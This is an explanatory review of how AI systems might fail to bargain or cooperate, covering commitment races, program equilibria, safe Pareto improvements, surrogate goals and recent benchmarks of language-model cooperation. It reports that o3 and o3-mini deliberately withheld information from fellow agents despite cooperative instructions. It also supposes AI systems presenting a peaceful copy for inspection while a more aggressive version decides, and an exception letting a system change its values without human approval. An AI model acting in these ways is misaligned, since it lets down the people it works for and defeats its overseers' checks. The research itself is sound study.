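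Fearon stresses that a declining state in B's position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. This problem might be acute for AI systems if their relative strength changed quickly. *Conflict*, from the textbook AI Safety Book, lists shifts in power among the factors that could lead AI agents to fight rather than negotiate.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If two equally strong sides are dividing 100 and the attacker wins 75% of the time, each expects 75 − 10 = 65 from attacking, and no split can give 65 to both. Repeated dealings could help the self-driving cars, but they cannot help a party whose first mistake would eliminate it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal, even in 1914. More plausibly, they narrow the range of splits both sides would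 accept. If the attacker won 55% of the time, that range would shrink from 40–60 to 45–55.

Disputes over indivisible prizes also tend to become commitment problems. Clifton gives the example of a holy site claimed by two countries. If the site is worth 100 to each and they are equally strong, a fair coin toss is worth 50 to each, while war is worth 40 after its losses. As with the two cars, the toss works only if something binds the loser to the result, because the loser can expect 40 by fighting and nothing by conceding. Fearon thinks that truly indivisible prizes are rare, because states can add money or concessions on other issues. He mentions that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to divide up construction contracts.

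States have no higher authority to enforce their promises, but software might make promises enforceable without one. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to make the kind of conditional promise that would help the fishing companies. Each company would submit a program that can read the other's program before setting the catch. Tennenholtz's program limits the catch if the two programs are identical and overfishes otherwise. If both companies submit it, neither can gain by switching to a different program, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

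*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional promises to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and a 1971 book by Howard. In Howard's book, only one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's. Programs let both players do so at once.

Tennenholtz's program is too strict, because it won't cooperate with a program that differs from it by one character. Caspar Oesterheld's version, which DiGiovanni and Clifton build on, responds to the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability ε it holds back unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. Without the unconditional option, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average. The unconditional option also lets others exploit the program a little.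 A company that always overfishes would earn 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is much less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's program to agents with private information. If ε is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 100, their bound implies that an agent can gain at most about 2 by departing from the agreed program. The programs in their construction have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could cooperate when it was being simulated and defect when its choice was real.

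A government cannot publish the exact procedure by which its successors will make decisions, or create a successor that wants to keep its treaties. Clifton suggests that two AI systems might do the latter through a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their agreement. In the two-year dispute, A and B would build it this year, while B was still strong. If they also gave it control of next year's prize, it could deliver B's 60 whatever A then wanted. The plan requires both the goal and the control, because a system with the goal but no control over the prize could do little to enforce the agreement.

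### Commitments that collide

Binding promises can also cause wars. Suppose A and B are equally strong and dividing 100, but each now loses 30 by fighting, so war is worth 20 to each. Before they negotiate, each can bind itself to accept no less than 70. If neither does, they split the prize equally.

| | B binds itself | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 20, 20 | 70, 30 |
| **A stays flexible** | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

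Suppose A thinks B will bind itself with probability x. Binding then gives A an average of 20x + 70(1 − x), and staying flexible gives it 30x + 50(1 − x), so binding is better if x is below 2/3. If both sides' estimates are below 2/3, both bind themselves, and each gets its lowest payoff in the table. They may fight even if their estimates are accurate. If each side binds itself with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they fight 4/9 of the time.

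Pressure to commit first makes matters worse. If B sees that A has already bound itself, B does best to take 30, so each side wants to commit before the other. In this *commitment race*, each may commit before learning what the other will accept or considering what happens if their demands clash. Perfect credibility does not solve the problem, because it leaves neither side able to back down after a clash.

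Fearon's account leaves out this cause of war because it assumes that states will find an efficient equilibrium if one exists. Economists who study bargaining have been less optimistic. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes a result by Vincent Crawford in which each side's cost of backing down is private information. If that cost is unlikely to be high, every equilibrium includes some possibility of disagreement. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when a group needs unanimous consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. An agreement among AI systems that gave each of them a veto would face the harder problem of reaching unanimous consent.

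People seem to handle commitments better than self-interested players would. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, responders could first bind themselves to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should have demanded €10, because the proposer would get only €2 by refusing. Most responders demanded roughly half or a little more. In another version, both people could bind themselves at the same time, and both tended to demand about half. In the late rounds of both versions, pairs lost almost no money to disagreement, while pairs who bargained without commitments still lost some.

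Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. An AI system might learn similar habits from human behaviour, but one that learned to bargain only by maximising its own winnings would have less reason to treat an equal split as natural. The participants also had many rounds to learn, and a mistake cost them a few euros. Two powerful AI systems might get no practice before their first serious conflict.

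Knowing when not to commit is the ability that helps most here. Clifton proposes research towards an "overseer's manual", which would tell people what kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their AI systems, and perhaps what to prevent altogether in the early stages. Its writers would only have to start the systems off well enough to keep them from locking in a disastrous demand before thinking it through, which would not require solving bargaining theory. Developers could examine and correct an AI system's habits in simulated standoffs before it met a rival, which voters cannot easily do with a head of government.

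Commitments can also include a fallback for when they conflict. Two systems might each commit to trying a second bargaining procedure if their demands are incompatible, and a third if their demands in the second are also incompatible. Safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was, are a more developed form of this idea.

### Whether the abilities would work in time

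DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were nearly as transparent as their model requires. The most basic difficulty is showing that a copy is genuine. An AI system could present a peaceful copy for inspection while a more aggressive version made its decisions. It could also make itself fully transparent after secretly starting a plan elsewhere. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that ruling this out would take substantial resources.

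One remedy is to run the inspected program on a computer that neither side controls, so that the program the rival has read is the one that acts. A commenter on the survey suggests that an agent could use a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, to commit itself to a particular neural network. Another option in the survey is an arbitrator with much more computing power than any of the parties. If the parties built it together and watched each other, none could easily bias it in secret. Where such an arbitrator would cost too much, the parties might rely on a network of trust instead. If A can verify B because they share components, and B can verify C because of their history, A and C can reach an agreement through B.

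Each remedy requires both sides to trust something other than each other, whether the computer, the builders of the arbitrator or the agent in the middle. This may still be progress, since checking one machine that everyone watched being built should be easier than checking a rival's entire stock of hardware. But the need for trust qualifies DiGiovanni and Clifton's claim that their secure box needs no mediator. Although the box makes no strategic decisions, both sides must be sure that it deletes what it should.

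Even a genuine copy may be unreadable. The survey points out that people share an evolutionary history and are adapted to cooperate, so they may find it easier to trust each other than independently trained AI systems would. Even a much smaller system might be hard for the inspector to understand. Biologists cannot fully explain the behaviour of a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. A commenter doubted that comparison, because biologists may know how the worm's neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI system could share both. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that independently trained systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate, which developers could do before the systems exist.

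Early systems may also be able to start a conflict before they can prevent one. Launching a destructive attack might require less skill than designing a trustworthy successor or reading a rival's neural network. Clifton warns that if the abilities develop in that order, early AGIs may be little better than people at solving these problems. AI companies could make up for some of what the systems lack by agreeing on a common format for commitments or setting up an arbitrator. But this would require rival developers to cooperate when they have the most reason to compete.

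Competition could also discourage transparency. A system that spent a year redesigning itself so that others could read it might fall behind one that spent the year getting stronger. But the readable system could make deals that nobody would offer an opaque one. The survey also cites an argument from interpretability research, which studies how AI models reach their outputs. Many different models can often do a task equally well, so some of them are probably understandable. The survey expresses doubt that this extends to general intelligence, and the evidence from narrow prediction tasks gives little reason to assume that it does.

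Some limits may also remain however skilled the agents are. Clifton considers civilisations of AI systems so complex that learning how willing one is to fight would require computationally intensive simulations of it. An approximate answer might be enough, though. In the example with the hidden strength, suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and has a test that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time. If the test indicates that B is strong, A's estimate that B is weak falls from 50% to 20%, which is below one third, so A makes the safe offer. War now happens only if B is strong and the test wrongly identifies it as weak, so the probability of war falls from 50% to 10%.

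But the same test can also make war more likely. Suppose instead that A initially sees only a 30% chance that B is weak. Without the test, A offers 50 and there is no war. With it, a result of "weak" raises A's estimate to about 63%, and A risks the low offer. There is a 14% chance that B is strong but tests as weak, so a test that is right 80% of the time raises the risk of war from zero to 14%, while a perfect test would keep it at zero.

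Clifton similarly warns that a partial improvement in the ability to make commitments could embolden agents to make more threats and increase the total losses from conflict. The essay's only support for this is unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose A threatens to destroy something worth 50 to B unless B pays 20, and A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. Half of all targets never pay. The rest pay if they expect to lose more than 20 by refusing. If A's commitment works 30% of the time, they would lose 15 on average by refusing, so nobody pays and A has no reason to threaten anyone. If the commitment works 50% of the time, they would lose 25 on average, so they pay. A then gains 7.5 on average from each threat, and a quarter of the threats end in destruction, which loses the two sides a combined 60 each time.

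Disclosure would help here, because A would leave alone any target that could prove it would never give in. But every target would then want to commit to never giving in before A made its own commitment, which would start another commitment race.

The survey gives more reason for hope about commitments to cooperate, because many ways to verify a commitment need the other party's help. A trading partner has good reason to take part in a long inspection, but the target of a threat would rather not hear about it. Similarly, a kidnapper cannot hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices whose workings are obvious from outside are an exception, because they suit threats much better than complicated trade agreements. For example, the Soviet Union appears to have built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation with little human involvement.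 Research on inspection that both sides must agree to therefore looks safer than research on making commitments credible in general.

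## Making failed bargaining less destructive

Suppose two AI systems want the same resource, and each can build a successor that must demand 60% of it. Each builds its successor before checking what the other has done. The demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down, so both systems end up in a conflict they would have preferred to avoid. The example comes from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026.

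These systems can make credible commitments, but they made them too early, as in any commitment race. Each could have added an escape clause that cancels its demand if the other system's demand is incompatible. But a rival that knew about the clause could demand 60% and wait for the other to give way, so each system has a reason to leave the clause out.

The systems could instead accept that they may fail to agree, and make failure less destructive. In Fearon's example, two equally strong sides dispute a resource worth 100, and war is worth 30 to each. If both had promised to simulate the war and honour the result, each would still demand 60 and have an even chance of winning, but would expect 50 instead of 30. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as an imperfect historical precedent.

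This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were.

### The desert and the armies

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff.

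| | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, refrains | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: army, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

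Whatever the other country does, either option with an army beats either option without one, so both commissions raise armies. If only one country then demands the desert, that country gets it, but if both do, they fight. Each wants to be the only one to demand it, and nothing in the game determines which one will be, so even two brilliant commissions may end up at war.

The parliaments can protect themselves by telling the commissions not to raise an army, and to treat the result as being as bad as a war if both demand the desert. The parliaments could enforce the second instruction by paying the commissions according to the payoffs of the armed game. The commissions then face the same payoffs in the unarmed game as in the armed one, so they should play it the same way. The only change for the countries is that they avoid a war when both commissions demand the desert.

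| What the commissions choose | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's notation, Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the game the commissions play under the new instructions, and Π(Γ) is whatever outcome they reach when they play Γ. If u stands for the countries' real payoffs, then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

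u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every country. It is a strict improvement if there is also some chance that at least one country does better.

The parliaments can welcome the instructions without knowing how likely war would have been without them. If that probability was w, each country gains 4w on average, which is never negative. For example, in one equilibrium of the armed game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then happens one time in sixteen, and the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

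The countries also don't need to agree on who deserves the desert. A coin toss would also give each country 1 on average, but if Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will back down, it expects 2 and will refuse the toss. Bobbesia may be equally confident, or may pretend to be. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this obstacle in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The new instructions avoid it because they give the desert to whichever country would have got it anyway.

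Many changes fail such a strict test. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how the two would play Chicken, so neither option is a safe improvement on the other.

The "certainty" in the definition rests on two assumptions. One is that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does. The other is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is riskier. A commission that found a pretend war less frightening than a real one might demand the desert more often, and the other country could end up with 0 when it would have had 1. Pay might not fully prevent this in human negotiators. It may be less of a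 problem for software whose only goal is to score well on the payoff table it receives.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives have no interests of their own, so alignment alone would not prevent the war they want to avoid. Their solution would even look like misalignment on the measure that Sourbut and colleagues proposed. It instructs Alice, who leads Aliceland's commission, to treat a harmless outcome as a disaster, which moves her preferences further from her country's. A developer who cared only about that measure would remove the instruction that protects both countries.

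Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could send troops and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Aliceland can therefore tell its commission to play the new game if Bobbesia's instructions match its own, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Bobbesia could then get at most 0 by giving different instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that instructions of this kind can make any safe Pareto improvement an equilibrium, as long as the original game would have given each player at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

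### Disputes with no harmless version

The desert game includes unarmed options that can stand in for the armed ones, but many games contain no such substitutes. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

The players can instead invent substitutes. Both countries could first promise to translate what their commissions write into actions, and each commission would then write "demand" or "refrain" on a piece of paper. If both wrote "demand", for instance, both countries would refrain. A computer can quickly check whether a *token game* like this can help. But the translation must not change the other payoffs, and it might in Chicken, where a driver wins admiration for taking a real risk.

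Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players add payments. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve, while a driver who dares against one who swerves gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Avoiding a crash would save the pair 24, but they cannot just keep it. Every other result already gives them the highest possible total, 6, so those payoffs have to stay the same. Making only the crash milder would change the game and might make the drivers bolder. Instead, they can sell an outsider a ticket for the saving. They promise that if both papers read "dare", they will actually swerve and each pay the ticket holder 12, which leaves each driver with −9 and gives the ticket holder 24. In equilibrium each driver dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36 and the ticket is worth 24/36, or 2/3. If the buyer pays that much in advance, nobody crashes and the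 drivers' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

To see how often such methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Adding payments to token games made improvements much more common and much larger. But random payoffs may not resemble those of real disputes, and the method assumes players can transfer whatever they value without limit or loss. Companies can do this with money much more easily than countries can with security.

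### A decoy for threats

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to blackmail. In the earlier example, A threatens to destroy something worth 50 to B unless B pays 20, and A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. Suppose A is certain to carry it out if B refuses, and B pays half the time. A then expects to gain ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 5, and B expects to lose ½ × 20 + ½ × 50 = 35.

Before anyone threatens it, B hands its affairs to a successor that values everything B values, plus a file of random numbers. The successor would mind losing the file as much as losing the thing worth 50, although B wouldn't miss it. A can now threaten to delete the file instead. If A would lose only 9 by deleting it, A expects ½ × 20 − ½ × 9 = 5.5, so it prefers to threaten the file. B still gives in half the time, but when it refuses, A no longer destroys anything B originally valued, so B's expected loss falls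 from 35 to 10.

The plan works only if A does at least as well by threatening the file as by threatening what B really values. If deleting the file reduced A's payoff by 12, A would expect only 4 from threatening it and would go back to the original threat.

The successor must also respond to the new threat exactly as it would have to the old one, which DiGiovanni calls *concession equivalence*. If it paid only 40% of the time to save the file, A's expected payoff would be 2.6, and A would return to the original threat. If it paid 60% of the time, A's expected payoff would be 8.4, which would encourage A and others to threaten B more often. DiGiovanni points out that an agent can achieve concession equivalence with a policy for responding to threats, without changing its goals more broadly. Such a policy fits the idea of a cooperative capability better than a surrogate goal does, because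 a surrogate goal changes what the successor wants.

A may suspect that the successor only pretends to care about the file. If A thinks there is a 10% chance of this, and that a pretender would never pay, it expects payment 45% of the time and will switch its threat to the file only if deleting it costs less than about 7.3. DiGiovanni suggests compensating the threatener for this risk by choosing a decoy that costs less to attack. But if A thought there was a 50% chance of pretence, it would have no reason to switch even if deleting the file cost nothing. A surrogate goal therefore depends on the threatener being able to inspect the successor and knowing that the system it inspected is the one that will decide whether to pay.

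According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research on the subject, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer later made the idea of surrogate goals more general and rigorous.

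Sometimes only one side has to change its representative. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and the robot in charge of it wastes effort guarding it from the other. The second robot's owner can make the guarding unnecessary by committing that robot not to steal. But the owner could also use commitments to force the other side into a worse deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people often retaliate when treated this way. In experiments with the Ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, people often settle on equal shares even though a purely selfish responder would accept almost nothing.

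### Different standards of fairness

It would be better still if the agents' demands did not clash. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied agents that clash because their developers trained them to follow different standards of fairness. Suppose one deal gives the first agent 4 and the second 1, while another gives each of them 2. An agent that wants the largest total will choose the first deal, and an agent that wants the worse-off party to get as much as possible will choose the second. An agent that wants to maximise the product of the two agents' average payoffs, another common standard, will choose to toss a coin between the deals. If each agent insists on its own standard, both may get nothing.

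Some deals are unreasonable by any impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues compare a deal that gives two agents payoffs of 15 and 10 with one that gives them 1 and 11. The second agent prefers the second deal, but it has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off agent with less. Ruling out such deals gives the agents less to disagree about, but they can still disagree over the remaining deals.

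The researchers trained agents separately, using methods designed to produce cooperation, and then paired them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to share the gains, pairs that followed the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different standards did much worse. In one game, some agents mistook their partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

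*Norm-adaptive* agents can follow more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues gave each such agent a list of standards. If an agent saw that the other was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own list. It punished only real cheating. In one of the bargaining games, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

But flexibility can be exploited. If one agent accepts either standard and the other accepts only the more equal one, they follow the more equal one. Each developer therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list of acceptable standards, and if they all do so, the lists may no longer overlap. The agents also played simple games, knew each other's payoffs, and used lists the researchers had written. Real negotiators who disagree about fairness may not even agree on what the possible standards are.

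A safe Pareto improvement can help even if the lists have nothing in common, but the agents may still disagree about which improvement to use. In the desert game, the countries could replace war, which gives each of them −3, with an outcome that gives each of them 1, or with one that gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia nothing. Both countries would prefer either outcome to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments, the method that most often creates an improvement, tended to make this problem harder, because payments let the players move gains from one to the other.

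### Would the agents use it?

Making conflict less destructive can encourage it. In the example with the 60% demands, a system that learned in time that its rival had committed to its demand would concede if the alternative were a real war, because taking 40 is better than a war worth 30. If the alternative is only a simulated war worth 50, the system has a reason to hold out. A rival that foresees this may refuse to take part in the simulation.

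*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents that do have beliefs about how others will play would each choose to take part. In DiGiovanni's account of the solution, each agent offers fallbacks that are no better for the other than conceding completely. In the 60% example, a clash would then leave each side with at most 40, which is 10 more than war but gives neither side a reason to hold out. The remaining 20 is wasted to avoid rewarding stubbornness. By offering a set of such fallbacks, the agents can also avoid the selection problem.

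A fallback doesn't always end the conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems bargaining over a successor's values. One demands that half of those values be its own, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get them. Under their *renegotiation* programs, both still make the same demands. If the demands clash, each proposes that they try to take over without doomsday devices, and they do so if the proposals match. Both systems prefer this to the original outcome, but anyone nearby might still be in great danger.

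DiGiovanni acknowledges that the result assumes agents commit independently and can each verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Without this verification, an agent cannot tell whether offering a less destructive fallback has made its rival demand more. The result also assumes that an agent does not expect rivals who reject the fallback to bargain harder against those who accept it. One of the paper's algorithms offers the fallback even to agents that do bargain harder. DiGiovanni thinks this is easy to fix but has not confirmed it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores less demanding commitments, where the other side can verify a breach afterwards.

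It is also hard to decide what "would have done" means. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part in the improvement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. Its demand depends on what it expected the rival to do, even though it doesn't depend on whether the rival actually takes part. Researchers disagree about whether that should disqualify the agent. Oesterheld has raised a related concern about people who plan to give an AI system a surrogate goal in twenty years. If they make riskier decisions in the meantime because they expect the surrogate goal to protect them, the plan has already changed how they bargain, which a surrogate goal is not supposed to do.

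For the same reason, an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it sets its demands first, knowing that any threats will later target a decoy it doesn't care about, it has little reason to demand less.

Oesterheld has also noted that beating the default isn't enough to justify an improvement. Aliceland might prefer the new instructions to the old ones and still look for a third set that serves it better. The equilibrium proof shows that Aliceland can't gain by abandoning the new instructions once Bobbesia has adopted them, but not why both countries would choose them in the first place.

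### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but he worries that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, might accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, and thinks it would add little risk. That seems optimistic, because the system itself would have to judge whether the exception applied.

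The 2026 agenda describes plans to test language models for several kinds of failure. A model might endorse a commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one, or fail to suggest an improvement where it would clearly help. It might misunderstand the concept, or be overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. It might also make an important decision without looking into safe Pareto improvements, despite having the time and tools. The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations such as *Welfare Diplomacy*. The group also wants to see whether models make better choices when given written material about safe Pareto improvements, and to share the resulting data with safety teams at AI companies.

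DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and results from current models may not carry over to future ones. Training a model to avoid these failures could also harm how it bargains elsewhere, so the group concentrates on narrow, obvious mistakes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* says the group has posted a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The update gives no failure rates. The group is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements, partly to learn which research tasks it can hand over to them. In April, DiGiovanni described current models as mostly poor at such reasoning, even with substantial context, but he was relying on his team's experience, not a systematic test.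 The group says its main bottleneck is its very limited capacity.

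## How well current AI systems cooperate with each other

Most tests of cooperation between language models involve problems such as sharing fish or haggling over a chair, which are simpler than safe Pareto improvements. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), one of two early benchmarks that are still common reference points, is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which agents run countries and must choose between conquest and the welfare of their own people. Games in which GPT-4 agents communicated more tended to end with higher welfare.

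The other benchmark, GovSim (2024), resembles the bay that North and South share. Agents take what they like from a pool of up to 100 units. What remains then doubles, up to the limit of 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5 (*Theory of Scene*, 2026). Five agents can therefore take 10 units each from a full pool in every round. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 units grow to only 50, and the same catch in the next round destroys the pool. Few of the models tested in 2024 kept the pool from collapsing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, which is more a lack of ability than of goodwill.

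The problem is still not trivial for newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a variant in which agents can change their own rules. In one setting, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8 rounds on average, GPT-5.4 Mini groups 10.2, and Qwen 3.5 Flash groups only 2.8. Because the variant has different rules, these figures don't measure how much models have improved since 2024.

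### A game in which helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested cooperation among agents with no conflict of interest. Ten copies of one language model played for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Every agent was told to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others to do so.

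Suppose agent 1 needs pieces 12, 40, 57 and 83 for a task and holds only the first two. On its turn, it sees its tasks, its messages, a memory of its earlier actions and thoughts, and a public directory of who holds what. The directory shows that agent 3 has piece 57 and agent 8 has piece 83, so agent 1 asks both. On their turns, agents 3 and 8 can send the true value, send a false one or ignore the request. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its copy. If both send true values, agent 1 can submit the task in the next round, earn the revenue and receive a new task. If agent 1 submits a false value, it pays a penalty, but the agent that lied does not.

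At that pace each agent finishes two tasks every two rounds, so the group finishes about 200 in the whole game. A simple program that always asks, answers truthfully and submits at once averaged 204. The researchers scored eight models as a percentage of that figure, with five runs for each. They then automated either the requests or the answers, to see which half of the exchange was failing. Results for four of the models were:

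| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared the information it had but was bad at asking for information or submitting tasks. OpenAI's o3 did both well when its requests were answered automatically, so its failure was in how it responded to other agents' requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information, and the models' private reasoning includes explicit decisions to do so.

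The o3-mini result is harder to explain. In the normal game, the model answered about 95% of requests truthfully and its groups finished half of the possible tasks, but they finished only 17% when the system made every useful request for them. Unwillingness to help should not alone cause that drop. The model may have coped badly with so many requests, or treated automatic requests differently from those made by other agents. Automating requests separates failures to answer from failures to ask, but it doesn't distinguish agents that are unwilling to answer from those that are unable to.

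Paying senders a small bonus for each truthful answer helps show whether a model is withholding information or executing the task badly. When researchers offered this bonus, models that had withheld information shared more of it, so they had been able to share it before. The bonus did less for models that executed the task badly. These models needed explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit, which roughly doubled their output.

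### Ability, generosity or a familiar test

An agent may cooperate because it has worked out that it gains from doing so, or because it is generous and willing to give up some of its own payoff for somebody else. It may also have recognised the test, because its training data included the game or because it can tell that someone is assessing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Only the first is a cooperative capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also separates the drive to work together on shared goals from one-sided charity, a tendency easily confused with it.

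Announcing when a game will end is one way to separate ability from generosity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the fishing companies' table. In the last round, an agent can no longer gain from the other's goodwill, so a purely self-interested agent should defect.

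Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth, as one would expect from an agent that cooperates when doing so benefits it. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and did so 57% of the time in the last, compared with a typical 10–20% for people. This may reflect generosity, or, as Affonso notes, the model may not have applied the reasoning about last rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

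Another approach is to keep the agents' instructions fixed and change the rules. *CoopEval* told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the Traveller's Dilemma. It ran every pairing of the models three times and scored the results on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. The average score was 7% in single games with no added rules, 59% when agents met the same partner repeatedly, 70% when they could delegate their moves to a mediator, and 80% when they could sign contracts that moved points between them. The models and their selfish instructions stayed the same, so generosity is a poor explanation for the increase.

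Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in *CoopEval*'s games that were played only once, as did every other recent model tested there. Models that tend to cooperate may therefore stop when they are told to pursue their own score, and many principals would give that instruction.

*CoopEval* also proves that each kind of mechanism can in principle support full cooperation, so a shortfall reflects how agents use it. Agents were worst at using reputations. When they met new partners and could see their records, the average was only 23–32%, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record at all. Under contracts, agents split the gains unevenly, which shows that an agent can help create a joint gain and still represent its principal badly. Gemini 3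 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too accommodating, earned 56%.

It is harder to rule out that models do well because they recognise the game. They did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *CoopEval* suggests that its frequent appearance in training data may be one reason. Affonso gave the options random labels, but a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs. A stricter test would keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. A model that is looking for joint gains, rather than repeating what it has read, should then change its answer.

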